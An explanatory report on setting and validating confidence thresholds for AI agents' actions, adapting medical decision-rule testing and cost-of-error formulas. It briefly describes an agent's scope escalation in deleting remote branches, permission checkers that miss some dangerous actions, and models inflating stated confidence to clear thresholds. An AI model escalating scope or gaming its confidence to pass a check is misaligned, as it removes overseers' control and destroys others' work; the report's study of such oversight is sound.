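# Deriving and validating confidence thresholds for the actions of AI agents

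## Threshold rules and the stages by which medicine tests its decision rules

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers and users often give the agent a threshold rule, which permits an action only when a confidence figure exceeds a set value. An example is "Delete a file only if you are more than 95% sure that nobody needs it", where the 95% is often a guess.

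Emergency doctors use rules much like an AI agent's confidence threshold to decide which patients need an X-ray, a scan or a blood test. Medical researchers have spent more than thirty years working out how to build such a rule from recorded cases, try it on new patients and find out whether using it does any good. A developer might be able to use the same steps to find out whether 95% is the right threshold for a given agent, or whether no threshold would work. This is an inference from medicine that still needs testing, since nobody appears to have taken an agent's threshold rule through all of these steps.

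These thresholds apply to single actions, unlike the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks, which concern what a model can do.

### The parts of a threshold rule

Programmers keep separate lines of work on a project in "branches", and old branches pile up. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes an incident from its internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, which usually holds the team's shared copy of the project. Anthropic gives this as an example of "scope escalation" that its automatic check on actions should block. Most old branches hold finished work that nobody will miss, but one may hold a colleague's only copy of something unfinished, and names and dates will not always show which one.

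Suppose the agent may delete a branch only if the confidence that nobody needs it exceeds 95%, and must otherwise ask the user. This rule has four parts. The confidence figure is the number that the software compares with the threshold, here an estimated probability that deleting the branch is safe. The agent or another model may produce it. The threshold is 95%. The permitted action is deleting that one branch. The fallback is what happens when the figure does not exceed the threshold. Here the agent asks the user, but it could also refuse or stop.

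The fallback deserves as much thought as the threshold, because it has drawbacks of its own. Claude Code originally asked the user by default to approve every file write and shell command, which amounts to a threshold that no confidence can reach. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe, but concedes that it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers bypass the checks altogether. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a permission checker, a separate model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed action before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default on four of its plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Even a permission checker that displays no confidence score must decide which actions to approve and which to block, so the same error rates can be used to describe its performance.

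### Counting a rule's errors

Take 1,000 deletions that an agent proposes, and suppose that someone later establishes which of them were dangerous. The counts are illustrative.

| | Dangerous | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stops the action | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Rule permits the action | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The rule stops 45 of the 50 dangerous deletions, so its sensitivity is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. It also stops 190 of the 950 acceptable deletions, a false-block rate of 20%. Medical papers usually report specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the rule clears. Specificity is one minus the false-block rate, so here it is 80%.

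Someone who relies on the rule will also want to know how many of the deletions that went through were dangerous. The answer is 5 in 765, or about 0.7%, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the rule. If 200 of the 1,000 deletions were dangerous, and the rule kept the same sensitivity and false-block rate, it would let through 20 dangerous deletions among 660, about 3%. There is a short way to do this sum. Divide the miss rate by the specificity to get what medical papers call the negative likelihood ratio, here 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. Then multiply the odds of danger before the rule by that ratio:

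(50 / 950) × 0.125 = 5 / 760

which are the odds of danger among the permitted deletions.

Raising the threshold can only stop more actions, so sensitivity and the false-block rate rise together. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts a 20% chance of residual tumour. Among 100 patients with that prediction, about 20 should have a tumour. The table of deletions allows only a rough check of calibration. Of the 765 deletions that the rule permitted, 760 were acceptable, so a well-calibrated agent's confidence would have averaged about 99% across them. Of the 235 that it stopped, 190 were acceptable, so the agent's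 confidence would have averaged about 81%. An agent whose confidence averaged 50% for those 235 would be badly calibrated, but the table would look the same, because the rule depends only on which side of 95% each confidence falls. Good error rates at one threshold are therefore not evidence that the threshold can be moved safely.

### One-way and two-way rules

The rule "delete only if confidence exceeds 95%" makes high confidence necessary for deleting, but not sufficient. An agent that is 99% confident that nobody has touched a branch for two years meets this condition, and may be right, but it still shouldn't delete the branch if the user meant only their own branches or wanted to see the list first.

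In medicine, Carmelli, Grock and colleagues (2018) draw the same distinction in *The Nitty-Gritty of Clinical Decision Rules*, between two-way rules, where either result leads to a recommendation, and one-way rules, where only one result does. Their example of a one-way rule is the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC), a checklist for clots in the lungs. It applies only to patients whose chance of a clot the doctor already puts below 15%. If such a patient has none of the features on the list, the chance falls below 2% and the doctor can stop looking. If the patient has one or more, a clot has not been excluded, but the rule does not recommend a blood test or a scan, so the doctor must decide on other grounds whether to order one.

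Any patient over 50 is PERC-positive, so a doctor who mistook PERC for a two-way rule would investigate everyone over 50 with chest pain. Heerink, Oudega and colleagues (2023) warn in *Clinical decision rules in primary care* that confusion over one-way rules can leave doctors unable to act or increase the testing that the rules exist to reduce.

The same mistake is worse when an agent makes it, because an agent that treats "delete only if" as "delete if" destroys things that nobody asked it to touch, while a doctor who misreads PERC orders unnecessary scans. To prevent this, the rule should state what happens on both sides of the threshold. Heerink and colleagues count this among the merits of the Oudega rule for deep vein clots, under which patients who score below 4 get a blood test and patients who score 4 or more go straight to ultrasound. A two-way version of the branch rule might let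 the agent delete above 95% confidence if the user has named the branches and a backup exists, and have it ask in every other case.

PERC's 15% limit also matters because the studies behind the checklist did not include patients with a high prior chance of a clot, and Carmelli and colleagues tell doctors not to use it on them. By the same reasoning, a threshold worked out for code branches should not be used for deleting customer records.

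### What each medical stage permits

Some medical researchers distinguish a prediction model, which gives a probability, from a prediction rule, which adds a threshold and sorts patients by it. Others reserve the term "decision rule" for one that recommends a course of action, and Cowley and colleagues report that such a rule needs more evidence before doctors use it to guide treatment. An agent's threshold rule is a decision rule in this sense because it determines whether the agent takes an action.

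Researchers develop and test a medical decision rule in three main stages. In derivation, they record many possible warning signs in patients, then use an independent test, the reference standard, to establish who had the disease. From these cases, the derivation set, they work out which combination of signs best predicts the outcome. Hess, Wells and colleagues (2008), in *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage*, add that whoever judges the outcome should not know the signs, and whoever records the signs should not know the outcome. In external validation, researchers apply the unchanged rule to patients from a different time, place or population, where it commonly makes more errors than it did on the derivation set. An impact study then compares results with and without the rule in use.

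A rule can be updated after any of these stages. A rule that does badly on new patients may need a different threshold or different signs, and the altered rule then needs its own validation. Rules also become outdated as tests and medical knowledge change. Heerink and colleagues note that the Oudega rule has stood almost unchanged for about 25 years, and they cite recent work that proposes a simpler version.

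Cowley and colleagues describe levels of evidence for decision rules, each of which allows doctors to rely on a rule a little more. A rule that has only been derived is unfit for use on patients, except arguably when its makers intend it for a single setting. A rule that has succeeded in one similar setting can be used cautiously on similar patients. Once it has succeeded in varied settings, doctors can trust its predictions. Doctors are justified in using it to make decisions only after an impact study shows that it improves care, and at first only in places like the one where the study took place. A threshold that a developer picked by hand falls below the lowest level because it does not come from recorded cases. Heerink and colleagues report that only a small subset of medical rules have had proper external validation, and only a few have had a formal impact study.

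### The Ottawa ankle rules

One rule that did go through every stage of testing is for sprained ankles. Emergency departments used to X-ray nearly everyone with a sprained ankle, although fewer than 15% had a fracture. Stiell (1991), in a master's thesis titled *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the emergency department use*, measured how two large university hospitals used X-rays for these injuries, then looked for a rule that could spare some patients the X-ray without missing significant fractures.

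*A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992) reports the derivation. Emergency physicians recorded 32 findings on each patient before the X-ray, first in a pilot with 155 adults and then in a main study with 750. Of 689 ankle X-ray series, 70 showed a significant fracture of the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the ankle. Under the resulting rule, a patient needed an ankle X-ray if they had pain near the malleoli and at least one of three signs: an age of 55 or more, tenderness of the bone at the back edge or tip of either malleolus, or inability to bear weight both just after the injury and in the emergency department. All 70 patients with fractures met the rule's criteria, a sensitivity of 100%. A companion rule for the middle of the foot identified all 32 fractures there.

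The ankle rule's specificity was only 40.1%, so about 60% of patients with unbroken ankles would still have been X-rayed. For an agent, this corresponds to a false-block rate of about 60%. But the rule would have cut ankle X-rays by 36%, because doctors were X-raying almost everyone. Similarly, if an agent asks permission for every command, even a rule with a high false-block rate could prevent many interruptions.

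*Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) tested the original rules on 1,032 new patients, again at two university hospitals. The rules caught all 121 malleolar fractures and missed one of 49 midfoot fractures. Doctors did not always interpret the rules the same way. In 116 patients, their agreement on the ankle rule had a kappa of 0.56, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The investigators then used their data to refine the rules, and tested the refined version on 453 more patients rather than count it as proven on the patients used to refine it. It caught all 50 malleolar and all 19 midfoot fractures. Because there were so few fractures, the 95% confidence interval for the share of malleolar fractures caught ran from 93% to 100%, so the data could not rule out a miss rate of several per cent.

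*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) provided the first evidence of the rules' impact. It covered 2,342 adults at two hospitals, before and after doctors at one of them began to use the rules. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at that hospital and rose by 2% at the other. The rules identified all 74 malleolar fractures. Among patients without a fracture, those who went home without an X-ray spent 80 minutes in the department, compared with 116 minutes for those who had an X-ray.

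A year later, Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995) reported a far larger trial in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*. They taught the rules to more than 200 physicians at eight Canadian hospitals, mostly through a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters. They then compared 6,288 patients from the year before the teaching with 6,489 from the year after. The share sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, with a drop at every hospital. The rules were no longer perfect in this trial. They would have missed six of 1,090 important fractures, given how the doctors interpreted them. The doctors ordered X-rays for those patients anyway, mainly because the ankle was badly swollen.

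The evidence that the rules did not increase missed fractures is weaker than the evidence that they reduced X-rays. In telephone follow-up of patients from the year with the rules, seven of the 1,301 who had not been X-rayed turned out to have a fracture, as did three of the 732 who had been X-rayed. The trial had no data on missed fractures for the year before, so it could not show directly whether misses had gone up. Unlike the 1994 study, it also had no hospitals that carried on without the rules. The two studies together are more convincing than either is alone.

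Later reviews pooled tests from many countries, and their results differ more than expected for such a simple rule. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003) combined 27 studies of 15,581 patients. The rules missed a fracture in 47 patients, or 0.3% of all patients. The miss rate, meaning the share of fractures missed, is much higher because most patients had no fracture. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 96.4% to 99.6% depending on the group of studies. The rule also did worse in studies where fractures were more common. For patients with a 15% chance of a fracture, the review estimated the chance after a negative result at 0.7% if the rule performs as it did where fractures were rarest, and 3.74% if it performs as it did where they were most common. Both figures assume the same base rate, so the difference comes entirely from the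 rule's negative likelihood ratio.

*Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa Ankle and Midfoot Rules* (Beckenkamp, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 66 studies and estimated the ankle rule's sensitivity at 99.4%, with lower accuracy in the studies least open to bias. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 studies of adults, with 8,560 patients, and estimated sensitivity at 91%. Individual studies ranged from 59% to 100%. The two reviews' estimates imply miss rates of 0.6% and 9%, a fifteenfold difference.

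Gomes and colleagues trace their low figure of 91% mainly to three studies. One took place in a military clinic. Another used modified criteria and counted fractures elsewhere in the foot, and it alone contributed 83 missed fractures. The third was an audit of past X-ray referrals, so it left out every patient whom doctors had not sent for an X-ray. On this evidence, the rule probably misses between less than 1% and about 4% of fractures when doctors apply it as written to the patients it was made for. Testing on new groups continues. *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, a study of 144 children and adolescents, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 54.8%.

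### From ankles to branches

To derive the branch rule, researchers would need a large set of recorded deletion proposals, each with its confidence figure. They would also need a reference standard, so someone other than the agent would have to find out whether anybody needed each branch. For external validation, they would apply the unchanged threshold to other teams' projects. In an impact study, they would compare lost work and hours of interruption in teams with the rule and teams without it. If the model were replaced by a new version, the rule would need revalidation, which is a repeat test of a rule already in use.

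The comparison is imperfect in some respects. In the eight-hospital trial, physicians still decided whether to order an X-ray, which is how the six patients with swollen ankles got one. The trial's results therefore describe the rules and the doctors together. An agent that deletes everything that clears the threshold has no person checking for what the rule misses, so its rule would have to be good enough alone.

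Getting doctors to use a proven rule is hard. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use* covers a randomised trial in which pop-up reminders raised use of the ankle rules from 62% to 93%. Software has an advantage in consistency because a permission checker can apply its rule to every action without a reminder, but it will apply a bad threshold just as consistently.

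The checklist a doctor uses also has no effect on whether an ankle is broken. But an agent's confidence figure may come from the same model that proposes the action, and if training rewards that model for getting its actions past the threshold, its stated confidence can rise above 95% without the deletions becoming any safer.

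## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

Whether an agent should need 95% or 99% confidence before it deletes a branch depends on how much worse it is to delete a branch somebody needs than to ask unnecessarily. Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat, and it applies to agents with little change.

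### The treatment threshold

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula from four costs: those of treating and not treating a patient who has the disease, and those of treating and not treating a patient who does not. Only two differences between these costs affect the decision. The benefit, B, is how much better off a patient with the disease is if treated than if untreated. The harm, H, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is if treated.

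If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. The doctor should treat when

pB > (1 − p)H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

If a treatment harms healthy patients a quarter as much as it helps ill ones, the threshold is 20%. If it harms them four times as much as it helps the ill, the threshold is 80%.

A single threshold can replace all four costs when making the decision, as *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* points out. Every threshold therefore implies a ratio of costs. A developer who picks 95% by hand treats a wrong deletion as 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Medical researchers use the same ratio when they score whole decision rules by their "net benefit".

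The probability must not include any allowance for the costs of error, or those costs will count twice. In an earlier survey, 553 practitioners greatly overestimated the chance of disease in written cases. Nixon and colleagues suggest that some of them made this mistake, reporting how ready they would be to act instead of how likely the disease was. On that assumption, the answers about pneumonia imply that doctors see undertreatment as 15.8 times as costly as overtreatment. An older study of doctors' attitudes gives a similar ratio, 14.7. The match is suggestive, but confirming the explanation would take a trial. An agent could make the same mistake by lowering its stated confidence because an error would be serious, when the threshold already allows for that.

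### Penalties for wrong answers

Researchers who study language models have arrived at the same formula from exam marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

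p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p > t. In the terms of the treatment threshold, B is 1 and H is t/(1 − t), so H / (H + B) equals t. A target of 90% needs a penalty of 9 points. For a target of 75% the 2025 text prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

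*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is λ points, the model should answer when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 95% for a penalty of 19. The idea is older than Pauker and Kassirer's paper. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that scoring with a confidence target is equivalent to the "reject option" that C. K. Chow described in 1970 for systems that may decline to classify something.

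Whoever writes an exam can choose the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues accept "somewhat arbitrary" targets, since any stated target allows objective marking. They consider penalties matched to real harms impractical, because the harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. The developer of an agent cannot choose the penalty arbitrarily. The harm from a wrong deletion depends on how much work it destroys, so a threshold that ignores the amount will be wrong.

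### Acting alone or asking

Suppose that deleting a branch somebody needs costs 360 minutes of repeated work, and that asking the user costs 2 minutes. Assume for now that the user is a perfect reviewer, who approves every acceptable deletion and stops every dangerous one. Let p be the agent's confidence that a deletion is safe, L the loss from a wrong deletion and k the cost of asking. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while asking always costs k. The agent should act alone when

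(1 − p)L < k

or

p > 1 − k/L = 1 − 2/360 ≈ 99.4%

Compared with asking, acting alone saves 2 minutes if the deletion is safe and loses 358 minutes if it is dangerous. By the same formula as the treatment threshold, the agent should act alone only if the deletion is more than 99.4% likely to be safe (358 / (358 + 2)).

On these figures, the hand-picked threshold of 95% is too low. An agent that was 97% confident would delete the branch without asking, with an expected loss of 10.8 minutes, when asking would have taken 2.

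The 360 minutes must be the average loss when somebody does need the branch. A developer who reduced it to 36 because only one branch in ten matters would count that chance twice and get a threshold of 94.4%. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn doctors about a similar error, which arises when the outcome a treatment should prevent is also part of the definition of the disease.

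### When the reviewer misses dangerous actions

Real reviewers approve some things that they should stop. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches. Asking now costs k plus the expected loss from dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through, so acting alone is cheaper when

(1 − p)L < k + (1 − p)(1 − s)L

which simplifies to

p > 1 − k/(sL)

This formula extends the treatment threshold. It was made for this example and is not a published result, and nobody appears to have tested it on agents.

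If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, a figure for human reviewers that a later section examines, the threshold falls from 99.4% to about 95.9%. It falls because asking this reviewer prevents so little damage that it is often not worth the 2 minutes, not because the deletions are any safer. At 97% confidence, the expected loss is now 11.3 minutes if the agent asks and 10.8 minutes if it acts alone.

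So the right threshold depends on the fallback, and with a poor fallback, every threshold leads to a lot of lost time. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed deletions, 50 of them dangerous, an agent that never asked would cause 18,000 minutes of lost work. Asking a perfect reviewer about every deletion would reduce the total time lost to 2,000 minutes, but asking the reviewer who catches 13.6% would reduce it only to about 17,550. A developer with the weaker reviewer would gain far more from a better reviewer than from a better threshold.

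Medicine has a close parallel, in which treatment corresponds to asking and disease to danger. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's threshold to treatments that sometimes fail, so the threshold depends on the chance that treatment succeeds. In the branch example, asking becomes worthwhile at a 0.6% chance of danger with a perfect reviewer and at 4.1% with the weak one.

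The formula leaves out reviewers who reject acceptable deletions. Counting them would make asking less worthwhile and lower the threshold further. The formula also treats s as fixed. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that a similar assumption about medical tests leads to too little testing, because the best cut-off for a test result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Similarly, a reviewer who knows the agent is unsure might check more carefully, which would make asking more useful than the formula implies.

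### Different actions need different thresholds

A single threshold can be right for all of an agent's actions only if all mistakes cause about the same loss. The losses below are invented, and asking takes 2 minutes in every case.

| Action | Loss if wrong (minutes) | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, reviewer who catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | 5 | 60% | Never ask |
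| Overwrite a settings file | 40 | 95% | 63% |
| Delete a branch | 360 | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| Delete customer records | 60,000 | 99.997% | 99.98% |

With a perfect reviewer, a 95% threshold is correct only for the settings file in the table. It makes the agent ask needlessly about scratch files, and it lets an agent that is 99% confident delete customer records without asking, at an expected loss of 600 minutes.

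### Acting, asking and refusing

An agent that can act, ask or refuse needs two thresholds. Pauker and Kassirer derived a pair for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where a doctor can treat, do nothing or order a test first. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, test if it is between the two thresholds, and treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

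The branch example can show how much the reliability matters. Suppose that when the agent refuses to make an acceptable deletion, the user spends R = 20 minutes doing the job by hand, and that refusing a dangerous one costs nothing. Refusing then has an expected cost of pR, and asking is cheaper than refusing when

p > (k + (1 − s)L) / (R + (1 − s)L)

With a perfect reviewer, the agent should refuse below 10% confidence, ask between 10% and 99.4%, and act alone above that. With the reviewer who catches 13.6%, it should refuse below 94.6%, ask between 94.6% and 95.9%, and act alone above that. The weaker reviewer therefore lowers the threshold for acting alone, but at most confidence levels where the agent would have asked a perfect reviewer, it should refuse instead. If the reviewer caught less than about 10.6%, asking would never be the best choice.

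Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a permission checker that makes this three-way choice. They ran an agent on real office software, including a password manager, a ticketing system and a medical records system, and recorded each action it proposed. Two language models labelled every action "execute", "ask" or "refuse". The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set themselves. They then trained a small model on 7,767 records, most of which came from this software or existing collections of agent tasks.

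The model gives a probability to each verdict. If "refuse" has the highest probability, the checker refuses. Otherwise, it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", allows the action if the result reaches a threshold, and asks otherwise. Changing the threshold therefore doesn't affect which actions are refused.

With a threshold of 0.68, the checker gave the right verdict on 91% of 1,436 test records. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have let through, and let through 5.0% of those it should have asked about. It refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 72.7% of the time, but Chen and colleagues had trained only their own model on cases labeled like those in the test. On an email service excluded from the training data, their checker's accuracy fell to 85.4%,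 and it asked about 16.5% of the actions it should have let through.

Chen and colleagues chose 0.68 because it gave the lowest sum of two error rates on the test set, needless questions and missed questions. They did not base it on losses. When they repeated the choice on separate data they got 0.65 and very similar results, so the figure is not an accident of the test set. But adding the two rates gives them equal weight, which makes little sense if one kind of error loses 360 minutes and the other loses 2. The same method gave thresholds of 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for the ticketing system. That order fits the riskiness of the services, but the method never measured the loss from a mistake on each. The 0.68 also cannot be compared with 99.4%, because it is a ratio of the model's verdict probabilities, and nobody has shown that it matches the chance that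 an action is safe.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that operators must choose the threshold by hand, and that finding a good value for a new setting may take trial and error. Their checker is a convenient place to put a threshold. Operators could calculate that threshold from the cost formulas once someone had calibrated the score.

### Losses that nobody knows

Few developers could say, to the nearest hour, how much time a wrong deletion would waste. Doctors have the same difficulty measuring the harm of errors, and Nixon and colleagues believe this is the main reason they seldom use the treatment threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the calculated thresholds have often looked implausibly far from those doctors use in practice.

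Nixon and colleagues propose working backwards from the probability, asking how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify acting. In their example, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Antibiotics would make sense only if undertreating her were about 16 times as bad as overtreating her. A doctor can be fairly sure that it is not, without putting a number on either harm. For an agent that is 95% confident and has a perfect reviewer, the corresponding question, which most developers could answer, is whether a wrong deletion would waste more than 40 minutes.

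A rough estimate of the loss is also useful. If the true loss from a wrong deletion is 180 minutes instead of 360, the threshold should be 98.9%, and if it is 720 minutes, the threshold should be 99.7%. All three losses give thresholds well above 95%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains models with a penalty for wrong answers, suggests choosing the penalty based on the resulting rates of error and abstention on development data. That is workable, but somebody still has to judge which combination of rates is acceptable.

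### Losses without a limit

Some losses have no sensible upper bound. As the loss L grows, the threshold approaches 100%, and the formula stops being useful because no agent could honestly report confidence that high. For such actions, a ban is better than a very high threshold. It does not depend on the agent's confidence, so it still blocks an agent that is wrongly certain.

Theory also suggests that requiring certainty is fundamentally different from setting a high threshold. Jiang compares the two for a learner that must find the boundaries of a box-shaped region from labelled examples. At any fixed threshold below 100%, a manageable number of examples is enough for a nearly perfect score, but if the learner may never be wrong, no finite number guarantees success once the box has two or more dimensions.

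Chen and colleagues' labelling scheme includes something like a list of bans, marking leaking internal data, wiping audit records and stealing credentials as "refuse" whatever the user intended. But a model applies the scheme, and in the test the model failed to refuse 7.3% of such actions. A ban that has to hold should be enforced through ordinary code or the agent's access rights, so that it doesn't depend on a model recognising the action.

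### Losses that fall on other people

The user spends the 2 minutes answering the agent's questions, but a colleague may lose the branch. If the user counts only the half-hour they would spend sorting out the problem, the threshold is 93.3%. Including the colleague's lost work raises it back to 99.4%.

Most medical models cover a simpler case, in which the benefits and harms fall on the same patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight that reflects how much the patient minds it, so a patient who minds it twice as much has a threshold twice as high. Patients can reasonably weight harms to their own bodies this way, but the user of an agent has no right to discount harm to a colleague's work.

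One answer is to count everyone's losses in L and let users raise the threshold but not lower it. *SAFETY SENTRY* partly follows this approach. Chen and colleagues gave their checker short notes on each user's preferences. A permissive note can change "ask" to "execute" for routine work, but a note to ignore a safety limit should not affect refusals.

### Learning the threshold from approvals

If users find it hard to state their tolerance for risk, software could infer it from what they approve. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a gateway that estimates the probability that a supervisor would approve each action. The gateway allows the action if the probability is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the probability is below a lower one, and asks the supervisor if it is in between. Each answer changes the estimates for similar actions, so refusing one command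 that destroys a database table lowers the estimated probability of approval for other such commands. Older answers count for less because people's tolerance changes.

Ou tested the gateway only in simulation, with an artificial supervisor, 18 tools and 1,500 decisions per run. In the validation phase, it decided 68% of actions on its own, 97.3% of them correctly. Across the phases that Ou scored, it asked the supervisor 508 questions, compared with 940 if it had asked every time. Its probabilities were less reliable, with an average calibration error of 19 percentage points. Ou also reports that the gateway learned no more from asking about the most uncertain actions than from asking about random ones, partly because it never rechecked actions it had become confident about.

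Even if a gateway predicted approvals perfectly, we would still need to consider losses. Ou still had to tune the two thresholds while capping the share of actions wrongly allowed. A more basic problem is that users may approve unsafe actions. If they approve most of the dangerous actions they see, a gateway that learns from them will learn to do the same. Their approvals also don't measure what a colleague would lose.

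People's choices may also be a poor guide to their losses. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that judgements about risk are especially unreliable and vary across domains. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, note that people give rare bad events more weight than their probability warrants. In their preliminary experiments on robots that move among people, a learner that ignored this tendency inferred users' preferences less accurately. Learned tolerance therefore seems best suited to actions that affect only the user and are easy to undo.

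### Thresholds finer than the confidence figure

A threshold of 99.4% is useful only if the agent's confidence is accurate enough to distinguish a 99.4% chance of being right from a 98% chance. That is a demanding requirement, given that Wang and colleagues found average calibration errors of 47 to 85 percentage points when ten models answered very hard exam questions. Agents may judge routine deletions much better, but checking this would take many records. At 99.4% confidence, only about one deletion in 180 should be a mistake, so even several hundred recorded deletions would contain just a few.

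A developer who cannot show that the figure is so precise can have the agent ask every time, which takes 2 minutes per deletion and is worthwhile if the reviewer is good. The developer can also make mistakes quicker to fix. If the software keeps a backup, so that restoring a branch takes 10 minutes, the threshold with a perfect reviewer drops to 80%. A hundred recorded deletions would be enough to show roughly whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.

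## How well a confidence figure predicts error

The cost formulas assume that an agent reporting 97% confidence is right 97% of the time. Language models can produce a confidence figure in several ways, and researchers have mostly tested these on quiz and exam questions, where the right answer is easy to look up. There is less evidence on how well the figures predict errors in actions, and it is less encouraging.

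### Where the figure comes from

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it must answer a multiple-choice question with a number from 1 to 4, the probability of the number it picks can serve as its confidence. This method takes little extra computation, but it suits short answers better than actions. A command to delete a branch is several tokens long, and a low probability may only mean that the model could have written the same command another way. Wang and colleagues point out that companies also often restrict outside access to these probabilities.

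Developers can instead ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in four models. Stated confidence was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4. A hybrid method shows the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the token probability of "true" as the confidence figure. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this hybrid and stated confidence on small open-weight models and found that most of the stated figures were near the top of the scale.

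A confidence figure can also come from agreement between repeated attempts. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers were consistent. The model abstained if it judged them inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer right answers. Agreement does not reveal a mistake that the attempts share. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to forecast whether coding agents would succeed at 100 programming tasks. The three forecasts agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

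The last source is a separate checking model, such as a permission checker. It can look at evidence that the agent ignored, but it is not necessarily more sceptical. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's code, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own work 23 percentage points higher than other models' work, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured GPT-5.2-Codex's work by 19 points. Every pairing was overconfident, so using another company's model as the checker would not have eliminated overconfidence.

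### Calibration and ranking

A confidence threshold is useful only if safe actions tend to get higher confidence than dangerous ones. Calibration alone does not ensure this. An agent that succeeds at 35% of its tasks and reports 35% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would permit all of its tasks or none.

Researchers measure calibration and ranking separately. For calibration, they usually compute the expected calibration error. They sort cases into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of cases that proved right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. For ranking, they use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

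Recent progress has been mostly in calibration. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Their confidence ratings were also generally better at separating successes from failures on simulated customer service, but not on a set of general tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, where some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones. A developer who saw only the calibration results might conclude that a threshold had become safer to use when it had not.

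Faulty records can also make an agent look worse calibrated than it is. The customer service test originally had 50 tasks, 24 of which contained errors. Calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues left out those tasks, because an agent that confidently does a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Recalibration

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. A developer collects cases with known outcomes, compares the agent's confidence figures with those outcomes, and fits a correction. The developer then needs to test the correction on other cases, just as doctors test a rule on new patients.

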